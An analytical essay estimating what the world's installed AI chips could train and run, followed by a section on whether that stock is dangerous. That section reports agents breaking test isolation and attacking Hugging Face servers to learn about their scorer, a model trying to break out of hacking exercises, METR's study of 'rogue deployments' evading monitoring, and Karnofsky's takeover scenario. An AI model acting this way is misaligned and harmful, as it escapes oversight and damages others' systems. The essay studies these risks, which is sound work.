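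Developers already train individual models across several sites. Google did so with its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023, and OpenAI with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, so that both could work on the same job. Both are among the world's largest sites. According to Epoch AI's figures, which are partly projections, they had about 1.2 million H100e between them by the middle of 2026, a little less than Colossus 2 has now.

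Using the whole stock would be far harder. Using even half of it would probably require linking more than the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database, which together hold 44% of the world's AI computing power. The sites also have chips from different makers, which need different software.

The sites would also have to exchange data. In ordinary training, each site processes its own share of the text, and after every step all the sites combine the changes to the weights that they have computed. A model suited to 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have about 28 trillion weights, for reasons explained below. At two bytes per weight, each site would have to send at least 56 terabytes per step. If each step covered a billion tokens, the run would have about 550,000 steps of 14 seconds each, and every site would need a connection of at least 32 terabits per second.

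A cable with many optical fibres can carry that. But a billion tokens per step is far more than Llama 3's maximum of 16 million, and beyond some point adding more tokens to a step barely improves it. With 100 million tokens per step, the connections would have to be ten times as fast.

Sites can also synchronise less often. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains for hundreds of steps before it exchanges updates with the others. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread over three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 as much as Grok 4's training, so it is weak evidence on whether the method would work across the world's largest data centres.

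Moving data remains a problem even with fast links. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that it would start to reduce utilisation substantially in three-month runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger steps or differently shaped models could raise that threshold. Still, a run on the whole stock would use nine times the estimated threshold, so 30% utilisation looks optimistic.

### Is there enough text?

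A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained over 400 language models to find the best division. Their result, often called the Chinchilla rule after the model they built with it, comes down to two equations:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

tokens ≈ 20 × parameters

Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 120 × parameters² for compute, so 100 times the compute is best used to train a model with 10 times the parameters on 10 times the text.

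| Chips used for 90 days | Million H100e | FLOP | Times Grok 4 | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 | 6.9 × 10²⁷ | 14 | 7.6 | 150 |
| Five frontier developers, December 2025 | 6.1 | 2.8 × 10²⁸ | 56 | 15 | 310 |
| All sold by the end of 2025 | 20 | 9.2 × 10²⁸ | 185 | 28 | 550 |
| All delivered by September 2026 | 40 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 370 | 39 | 780 |

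Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They had already adjusted for text quality and for the benefit of training on the same text several times. That is probably enough text for a run on Colossus 2, but a run on all 20 million H100e would probably need nearly twice the estimated stock.

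The rule may also underestimate how much text is needed. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 39 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio, using the same compute would take about 780 trillion tokens. Companies that serve users have a further reason to prefer smaller models, which cost less to run, but training a smaller model with the same compute takes more text. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need about 3,100 trillion tokens to use up 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

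Developers can fill part of the gap with synthetic data, meaning text that other models write. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the generating model and the trained model are the same size and the developer keeps all the text, generating it adds a third to the compute needed to train on it. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, generating the text takes more than three times as much compute as training on what is kept. Filtering matters because models trained repeatedly on the raw output of earlier models lose the rarer patterns in human writing. Keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this.

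Reinforcement learning requires much less text. The model attempts a task (such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code), a program checks the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. One attempt can take tens of thousands of tokens and yield only a pass or fail, so a modest collection of tasks can use a great deal of compute. The developer instead needs difficult, varied tasks that can be checked automatically, which are much easier to find in programming than in subjects like history.

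Reinforcement learning also suits scattered chips. Distant sites can generate attempts and send back only the finished text, as long as they receive the updated weights now and then. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025. A very large run made up mostly of reinforcement learning could therefore avoid both the shortage of text and some of the traffic between sites. But the Chinchilla rule describes learning from existing text, so it can't be used to estimate what such a run would achieve.

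### Chips that already have other work

The five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. Even if they had pooled all the chips they used to train one model, they could have performed only 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the rest would have been offline for those three months.

Each company divides its chips among final training runs, inference and experiments. Epoch AI reports that experiments use more compute than final runs at other labs as well as at OpenAI. It made this comparison for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using each company's compute spending and the models it released a quarter later.

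Developers need those experiments to prepare for the final run. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, argues that a developer has to get its algorithms right before it bets on a long and expensive run, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. A company that cancelled its experiments would free up chips for the final run but have less reason to expect that run to work.

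Dean forecast that in 2027 a leading developer would use about 20% of its computing power for training runs, 20% for generating synthetic data, 35% for research experiments and 20% for serving customers. In December 2025, 20% of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would have been about 350,000, enough for a 90-day training run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is close to the informal estimates for the largest models of 2026. The size of recent runs therefore fits how developers divide their chips, and we don't need to suppose that they have secretly trained something much larger.

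Money is another obstacle. OpenAI seems to have paid about $2 per hour for each H100e in 2025. At that price, renting 20 million of them for 90 days would cost about $86 billion, while Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for all its computing in 2026 at around $50 billion. The actual cost would be higher, because a buyer who tried to rent every chip in the world would drive up the price.

### What scaling laws predict

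Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's compute, size and data to its prediction error, which researchers call loss. The loss measures how surprised the model is, on average, by the actual next token. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, its loss on it is −ln *p*. The 2022 researchers fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 411 ÷ tokens^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

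For a run of Grok 4's size, divided between parameters and tokens according to the rule, the two shrinking terms add up to 0.090. Colossus 2 could reduce that sum to 0.061 in 90 days, and the full 20 million H100e could reduce it to 0.042. The largest run would therefore remove a little over half of the removable error, but total loss would fall only from 1.78 to 1.73. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 16.9% to 17.7%.

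A shortage of text would make the training run less valuable, perhaps much less, but not pointless. With only 300 trillion tokens, the developer could spend the same compute on a model with 51 trillion parameters. According to the formula, the removable error would then be 0.045 instead of 0.042, about the same as if the developer had 45% less compute. With 100 trillion tokens, the low end of the estimate, the effect would be equivalent to losing six-sevenths of the compute.

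These decimals are not very reliable. A run of 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 160,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla, which was larger than the runs used to fit the formula. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data and got different constants, which imply a 60% cut in the removable error instead of 54%. The formula is also based on the data and model designs of 2022.

### Why lower error doesn't translate directly into abilities

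A model's loss is an average over tokens, most of which are easy to predict or unimportant. A model can lower its loss by predicting punctuation slightly better or by learning to find the mistake in a proof. Mistakes in proofs are rare in ordinary text, so a large improvement at finding them may hardly change the average.

Small changes can also add up over a long task. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the job 13% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 37% of the time. But no formula converts a model's loss into its success rate per step, and the calculation changes if the model can check and correct its own work.

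We can instead compare the extra compute with past progress. Frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year and algorithms have improved about 3-fold a year, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. At that pace, a 185-fold increase from chips alone equals 1.9 years of growth. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms contribute between 2-fold and 6-fold a year, which gives a range of 1.5 to 2.3 years. If compute from more chips is worth as much as compute saved by better methods, a run on all 20 million H100e with Grok 4's methods would have produced a model about two years ahead of Grok 4.

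The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training have improved by only 6 points a year. Training compute seems to have grown at much the same rate throughout, although Epoch AI cautions that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. So the faster progress must owe a good deal to reinforcement learning and to letting models reason at length before they answer. A larger training run with older methods would not have reproduced it.

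### Do large gains remain?

The disappointing evidence comes mainly from 2025. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, but it did worse on mathematics and coding tests than the company's much smaller reasoning models. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers. Grok 4 followed a few months later. According to Transformer, xAI had pretrained it (trained it on existing text) on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The scaling law itself predicts diminishing returns to compute. With the original constants, each halving of the removable error takes about 110 times as much compute, and with the revised ones about 50 times.

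Those who expect large gains can argue that neither model was a clean test of scale. OpenAI's small reasoning models had extra training that GPT-4.5 lacked, and Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI's recipe lacked improvements its rivals had found. If so, better methods compensated for smaller size, and a developer could apply the same methods to a large model. The increases in scale were also small. The benefit of a few times more compute may be hard to notice in use, but a run 180 times larger than Grok 4's would equal three or four such increases in a row.

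The evidence from 2026 somewhat favours this second view. Many observers believe that Anthropic's Mythos models had considerably more pretraining than earlier models, and take their strength as a sign that larger pretraining runs still improve models. But Anthropic hasn't published their size or training compute, and the models also had extensive reinforcement learning. Separating the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning would require comparing two models that differed only in scale, and no developer has published such a comparison near the size of Grok 4.

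## How many copies of today's models could the existing chips run?

If every chip sold by the end of 2025 ran a language model with 100 billion active parameters, together they could generate about 20 billion tokens per second. That is enough for 400 million copies running at once, with each copy generating 50 tokens per second. Long prompts reduce the number of copies, to around 8 million in the worst case below.

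A copy here means one stream of output, such as one conversation or one coding agent. Copies on the same chips share one set of weights, so an extra copy needs memory for its own conversation but not for another full model.

### From operations to tokens

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for a given token. Each takes about two operations, so

tokens per second = peak operations per second × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

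A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 200 billion operations to generate a token. An H100 at 10% utilisation performs about 200 trillion useful operations per second, enough for 1,000 tokens per second. The reference stock of 20 million H100e would generate 20 billion tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second per copy, the 40 million H100e delivered by September 2026 could run 800 million copies, and the 26 to 32 million that were probably in operation could run 520 to 640 million.

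The 100 billion is a guess, because the leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, though prices provide some evidence. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla guess that OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin, while Moonshot sells close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then cost nearly four times as much to run as Kimi, which suggests it has about 120 billion active parameters if cost is proportional to their number.

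The 10% is also a guess. Dean assumed it for OpenAI's service in 2024 and got about 2 trillion tokens per day, counting both user input and model output. That agreed with his extrapolation from a public remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but Dean had to guess how fast the output grew during the year.

Serving speeds are a better test. SemiAnalysis's benchmark of a trillion-parameter Kimi model, described earlier, recorded about 3,080 tokens per second on a B300, or 4.4% of the chip's 8-bit peak. devrandom's 2024 forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* gives about 2,000 tokens per second for an H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model, or 14%. So 10% is in the right range but could easily be off by a factor of two for any particular model.

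### What long prompts cost

The simple formula leaves out the time chips spend processing prompts and fetching key-value caches from memory. Emberson and Sevilla model both for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200s.

Suppose each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, two-thirds of it for reading the prompt. Moving data takes 869 milliseconds for the weights, however many users there are, plus half a millisecond per user for the caches. The rack can overlap the two by starting on the next prompts while it waits for memory, so a batch takes as long as the slower one:

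time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × users, 869 + 0.5 × users)

When the number of users rises from 100 to 869, the time per batch rises from 919 milliseconds to 1.3 seconds, and the rack generates 667,000 tokens per second instead of about 109,000. Beyond 869, adding users slows everyone down without increasing total output. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches this point at only 130 users, because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones and that work grows with the square of the prompt's length.

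Real racks are slower than this. Emberson and Sevilla fitted their model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design, and found that the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This correction lowers their fuller calculation for the rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The fastest of those runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the corrected figure is still partly an extrapolation.

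The table gives their totals for all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, then those totals converted to the reference stock and a model with 100 billion active parameters. Those Blackwells had about 40% of the world's computing power, so the conversion multiplies by 2.5 for the larger stock and then by 32/100 for the larger model.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Kimi K2.6 on Blackwells (tokens per second) | 100-billion model on 20 million H100e (tokens per second) | Copies at 50 tokens per second |
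|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 16 billion | 320 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 4.8 billion | 96 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 400 million | 8 million |

The conversion is rough. It overstates the performance of older chips, which have slower memory and can't do 4-bit arithmetic. But a larger model doesn't necessarily need a larger cache, so dividing by model size may lower the estimate too much for the longest prompts.

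The result is close to the simple formula's 400 million copies for short prompts, but 50 times lower for long ones. Long prompts are common in the work people most want copies to do. Agentic coding requests average around 25,000 tokens, and a session can reach several hundred thousand.

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the chips read each 128,000-token prompt from scratch. In a real session, most of the prompt repeats the previous request, so the operator can keep the old cache and have the chips read only what is new. If the whole prompt were already in the cache, the limit would be the bandwidth available to fetch it. At 30% of peak bandwidth, the same Blackwells could then write over a billion tokens per second with Kimi instead of 500 million.

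The caches of idle conversations take up memory that active ones need. SemiAnalysis reports that operators have to move some of these caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and fetch them back efficiently. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hardware, now tests this kind of work by replaying real coding sessions and counting how many agents a system can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

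Newer chips help most with long prompts. The stock of chips, measured in H100e, doubled from the end of 2025 to September 2026, which would raise the 8 million copies to 16 million. Agentic inference capacity grew faster, by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026 on Epoch AI's index. Nine months of growth at that pace would raise the 8 million copies to 25 million.

Larger models and longer reasoning both reduce the chips' useful output. A model with 10 trillion active parameters takes 100 times as many operations per token, so the simple formula gives 4 million copies instead of 400 million. Longer reasoning doesn't change the number of copies, but each copy takes longer to answer. In Nvidia's wedding-seating demonstration, the reasoning model needed about 18 times as many tokens as the conventional one, so the same chips could answer about an eighteenth as many questions.

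### How much of this capacity is already in use?

Google has said it serves 1.2 billion tokens per second, a figure that probably includes prompts as well as output. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens in a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. If eight of every nine were prompt tokens, the world's models were generating about 570 million tokens per second, the output of 11 million copies running at 50 tokens per second each. That is far below the hundreds of millions of copies in the table's first row, but many of the chips were training models, running experiments or recommending videos.

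OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference in 2025. Half of the 1.74 million H100e it had in December could run about 17 million copies of the 100-billion-parameter model with short prompts. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's user base at around one billion, so about one in 60 users could be getting an answer at any moment.

Demand could soon exceed supply. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens per day, and that the $300 daily allowance reported for some Apple engineers would buy 25 million from Kimi. About 14 million software engineers use AI every day. At those rates, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The Blackwells could meet even the top of that range with 25,000-token prompts, but only an eighth of it with 128,000-token prompts.

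By the same authors' estimates, the number of tokens processed has been growing about 10-fold a year, and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold a year. The first figure mixes small models with large ones and includes prompts, which have become longer, so it isn't a reliable measure of demand for any one model. But there are other signs that capacity is short. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. Someone who wanted to run tens of millions more agents would mostly have to take chips from existing users rather than use idle ones.

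### Why the chips that train a model can run so many copies

When a developer finishes training a model, it already has enough chips to run many copies. devrandom gives the example of Llama 3, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter version and each copy needs 40 tokens per second, a chip can run 50 copies and the cluster can run 1.2 million. devrandom expects roughly the same ratio of copies to chips for the first model as capable as a human, and calls the result an extreme compute overhang.

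The number is so large because a training run processes a huge amount of text in parallel. The 90-day run on Colossus 2 from the previous section would train a model with 7.6 trillion parameters on 150 trillion tokens. One copy processing 50 tokens per second would need 95,000 years to get through that text, so finishing it in 90 days is equivalent to running 385,000 such copies at once. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on one, but the chips' utilisation is also only about a third as high (10% instead of 30%). These differences cancel, so the cluster could run about 385,000 copies of the finished model.

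Larger training runs widen the gap, according to a comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 100 times as many chips would train a model 10 times as large and could then run 10 times as many copies of it. If the developer instead improved its models by having them reason for longer, it could do fewer tasks at once.

The main objection to devrandom's figure concerns memory. A reply to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* supposes that a human-level model needs 100 trillion parameters and that each copy's cache takes up just 1% as much memory as the weights. A million copies would then require about 10 million GPUs.

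The objection is much weaker for the models of 2026. Kimi's cache for a 128,000-token conversation takes up 4.5 gigabytes, which is indeed about 1% of the size of its weights, but the weights are only 500 gigabytes. The caches of a million copies would fit on about 24,000 GB200s. Reading all those caches 50 times per second would take about 93,000 GB200s at 30% of peak bandwidth, which is still less than 1% of the chips delivered by September 2026.

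A developer can also run fewer copies at higher speed. Dean calculates the tradeoff for a hypothetical 2027 inference chip with a memory bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second and the computing power of 100 H100s. One chip could hold a 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, along with the caches of 440 copies. It would read 16 terabytes for each step and generate 45 tokens per second for each copy, so 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies. If the developer instead spread the model over groups of ten chips and ran only ten copies on each group, the same 1,000 chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall by more than 90%.

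Dean accounts for the chip's memory limits but not its arithmetic speed. Generating 440 × 45 tokens per second with a 10-trillion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, twice the assumed chip's 8-bit peak. Even with 4-bit arithmetic at double the speed, it would need 100% utilisation. His forecast for early 2027 has the same problem and is probably too high by a factor of two or more. In that forecast, a leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. His forecast for the end of 2027, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, is easier to reach because he expects the model to have shrunk to 2 trillion parameters by then, but it would still take half of the chips' 8-bit peak.

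### How much human work is that?

The simplest way to turn tokens into work is to decide how many tokens equal a day of human labour. The reference stock writes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens per day by the simple formula. Published exchange rates give very different answers:

| Basis | Tokens per 8-hour workday | Workdays of output per day |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 256,000 | 6.7 billion |
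| Energy essay, revised | 10 million | 170 million |
| Energy essay, original | 140 million | 12 million |

The top row comes from another reply to devrandom's post, which puts human thought at about 9 tokens per second. The other two rows come from *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author cut the estimate by a factor of 14 after publication. The table treats all the tokens as output. If the essay's 10 million tokens include prompts, at 25 prompt tokens per output token, only about 400,000 are output, and the essay's result is then close to the top row's.

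The thinking-speed rate, which counts 256,000 output tokens as one person's day of work, almost certainly overstates how much work models do. Meta's employees averaged about four times that many tokens per day, which would mean that Meta's models were already doing about four times as much work as its whole staff. Many of the tokens go to failed attempts, reasoning that a person would skip, and text that nobody uses.

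Another approach is to compare costs. At the $2 per hour that OpenAI seems to have paid, 20 million H100e cost $960 million per day. The essay originally assumed $5 per million tokens, so a workday's output cost $700, and that money would buy 1.4 million workdays. With the revised price of $1 per million, a workday costs $10 and the same money buys 96 million. These prices come from a market in which nobody is trying to rent all the chips, and a workday's worth of tokens isn't the same as a day's work done properly. What matters to a buyer is the cost of a finished task:

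cost per finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose each attempt at a task uses $5 of tokens and succeeds half the time, and an engineer spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt. A finished task then costs $50 on average, and would still cost $40 if the tokens were free.

Evaluators also measure the length of task a model can complete, in the time a skilled person would need, at a stated success rate. The required reliability makes a great difference. Take a hypothetical model that completes half of all eight-hour tasks. If it is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, then

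success rate = 0.5^(task length ÷ 8 hours)

This model completes 90% of tasks that take a person 1.2 hours, but it reaches 99% only on tasks that take seven minutes or less. An employer who can easily discard failures could give it a full day's work, while one who can't tolerate mistakes could give it only short tasks. This method identifies the jobs that copies could do, not the number of workers they would replace, and a person still has to estimate what share of human work those jobs make up.

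### Why a million copies are not a million workers

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote of 101 copies would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 60% of the time if they all made the same errors. In that second case, using another copy to check the answer wouldn't help either. Real copies are somewhere in between because random choices during writing can lead them to different answers, but voting can't fix errors caused by a gap in what they all learned.

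One advantage of identical weights, devrandom notes, is that a developer can train one copy on something new and immediately give the update to all the others, which human workers can't do. A critic replied that training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, so a million specialists couldn't simply combine what they had learned. But the copies wouldn't need to train separately. Another participant suggested that they could send their hardest cases to a central group of chips, which would keep training one model and distribute the result. Developers already train game-playing systems in a similar way. Central training would avoid the problem of combining what specialists had learned, but the copies would still share the same blind spots.

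It is also unclear how much many copies can do that one copy can't. A commenter argued in 2024 that combining many runs of GPT-4 improved its results only slightly, and expected groups of AI systems to resemble human organisations, which do more work than any one member but aren't much smarter. The argument was about models that needed carefully hand-written instructions to work together, so it is weak evidence about newer models trained for long agentic tasks.

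Checking the copies' work also takes labour. If a million copies each finished a task every hour and each result took a person five minutes to review, about 83,000 people would have to be reviewing at any moment. Covering nights and weekends would take around 350,000 people working 40-hour weeks. Automatic tests can replace much of this reviewing in programming and mathematics, but much less of it in work such as legal advice or management.

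Some work also can't be divided. If a share *s* of a project has to happen in sequence, *n* copies can speed it up by at most

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, 1,000 copies finish it 9.9 times as fast as one copy. A million copies finish it about 10 times as fast, so the extra 999,000 save almost no time. Faster copies would help more, and a copy writing 50 tokens per second is already several times faster than the estimate for human thought. But writing faster doesn't shorten a clinical trial or the wait for a customer's reply.

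Copies doing AI research would also have to share chips with their experiments. This is why Dean expects a leading company at the end of 2027 to use only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. By his figures, each of the 600,000 copies would have fewer than nine H100e for experiments.

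## Could the existing chips be dangerous if neither chips nor algorithms improved?

Existing models on existing chips can already do serious damage, and most kinds of damage would use only a tiny part of the stock. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on another company's servers, probably using less than a thousandth of the computing power of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The risk of a far larger catastrophe, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems, is harder to judge because it depends on how capable a model would become if a developer trained it with today's methods on a large part of the world's chips, which nobody has tried.

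### What stays frozen

The fixed-algorithm case assumes that chip designs, model architectures, training methods and the software that runs models stay as they were in late 2026, and that no new chips are added. People could still use the existing chips and methods differently. A developer could apply known methods in a much larger training run, and companies could run more copies of models. People who now lack access to the strongest models could gain it, and users could find new purposes for them.

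Scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools and splits its work into steps, are a borderline case. In the fixed-algorithm case, anyone may put an existing scaffold around an existing model, but a better scaffold would count as a new algorithm. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a software-engineering test by almost 40%, though the gap has since narrowed.

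Assuming that neither chips nor algorithms improve also rules out improvements made by AI systems, such as a better training method discovered by copies of a model. This removes one of the most commonly discussed routes to danger. Chips also break, and at the failure rate estimated earlier, half of the stock would be gone after a little over seven years.

### Three claims about the stock

The claim that the installed chips are dangerous could mean that they are sufficient for a disaster, even if nothing more is built or invented. It could mean that a stock of this size is necessary for one, so that a much smaller stock would remove the danger. Or it could mean only that the chips increase a danger that comes from the models, because they let more copies run and more people run them.

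Any of these can be true without the others. If one chip is enough for a fraud campaign, the world's stock is more than sufficient for it but far from necessary. If automating 50 million office jobs took 10 million chips, a large stock would be necessary, but it would be sufficient only if the models could do the work.

### What existing models can already do

The argument that the existing chips are enough to be dangerous starts from what models can already do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In expert-led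 tests, Astra defeated the protections of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

The rating describes Astra's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI judged the safeguards strong enough for release, and at first planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

The July attack shows what happens when many agents with such abilities run at once. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging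 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on dozens of its servers. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about the program that scored their exercises.

At the rates in the previous section, running 1,200 copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 60 H100e if the prompts are short and 3,000 if they are very long. The higher figure is probably the better estimate for agents. It is 0.015% of the reference stock, and a model five times larger would still need less than 0.1%.

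The evidence on biology concerns how well models help with planning and laboratory work. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, those odds would mean that about 34% of the model group did, not 47%. AISI also found that models beat human experts at troubleshooting experiments but still struggled to complete one common design task from start to finish. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, so it probably understates what newer ones can do.

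Known methods could also produce stronger models. As calculated earlier, a 90-day training run on the whole reference stock would be worth roughly two years of recent progress. For example, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded the trend (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Two years at that rate would multiply the length by more than 30. But a larger run with known methods wouldn't reproduce the part of that progress that came from new methods.

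### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

A danger could also come from the sheer number of copies, even if each was no more capable than a person. A well-known version of this argument is Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published on his blog in 2022. It runs as follows:

1. A developer builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person can do by working remotely.
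2. Training this AI takes vastly more computation than running it, so the chips that trained it can run several hundred million copies for a year.
3. The copies earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their number grows into the billions.
4. The copies coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity.
5. They obtain servers that people can't shut down, for instance by recruiting human allies or by deceiving the companies that run them.
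6. A population that large, with human skills and resources of its own, can develop enough military power to win.

Karnofsky gets the number in the second step by assuming that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. He assumes the fourth step and discusses why AI systems would do this in other essays.

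The chips delivered since then come close to his numbers. At 10% utilisation, the reference stock could run 40 million copies of Karnofsky's AI, and the 40 million H100e delivered by September 2026 could run 80 million. If each copy worked at human speed around the clock, 80 million would work as many hours as 340 million people with 40-hour weeks, or about 7% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky's own figure was 5% to 10%. Training his AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP, which the reference stock could perform in 2.7 years at 30% utilisation.

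Freezing algorithms greatly weakens the third step, because the copies can't make themselves more efficient. Nobody can build new hardware for them either, so they can only increase their number by taking chips from other users. They could reach tens or hundreds of millions but not many billions, unless the model needed much less computing power to run than Karnofsky assumed.

The first step is more important because the others can't begin without it. The closest thing to a direct test is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), produced with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but that they couldn't make it very robust against security and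 monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months because AI abilities were advancing rapidly. If algorithms stayed fixed, such advances could come only from larger training runs.

So Karnofsky's argument applies to the fixed-algorithm case only if a very large training run with known methods could produce the AI he describes. If it could, enough chips already exist to run that AI in dangerous numbers.

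Karnofsky also considers a world that restricts human-level AI to a small part of its computing power. He describes it with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could make a few copies of itself, earn money and rent more chips until it had a large population of copies. The size of the stock matters most directly here, because an AI that escaped into a world with few chips would have little room to grow.

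### Chips do nothing on their own

The simplest objection is that accelerators are inert. The same 20 million H100e could run nothing but weather forecasts and video recommendations. Any risk comes from what the models running on the chips can do and tend to do, so a count of chips measures the wrong thing.

OpenAI's tests after the July attack support this objection. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and checked whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, tried in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker, and the chips can't explain that difference. But these were OpenAI's own simulated tests, and a model that behaves well in them may behave differently elsewhere.

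There is also little evidence that models try to cause harm unprompted. AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself by the time of its trends report. Sharma (2026), in *From chatbots to hackers*, points out that most of the year's incidents happened during deliberately difficult cyber tests, sometimes with reduced safeguards, rather than in attacks that AI systems launched independently in the wild. In September, OpenAI told ITPro that its continuing review had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

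Still, the software that chips need to be dangerous already exists in the fixed-algorithm case, and too many copies of capable models are in circulation for anyone to recall them all. A model's own tendencies also matter less when a person intends to use it for harm. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them, including to undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

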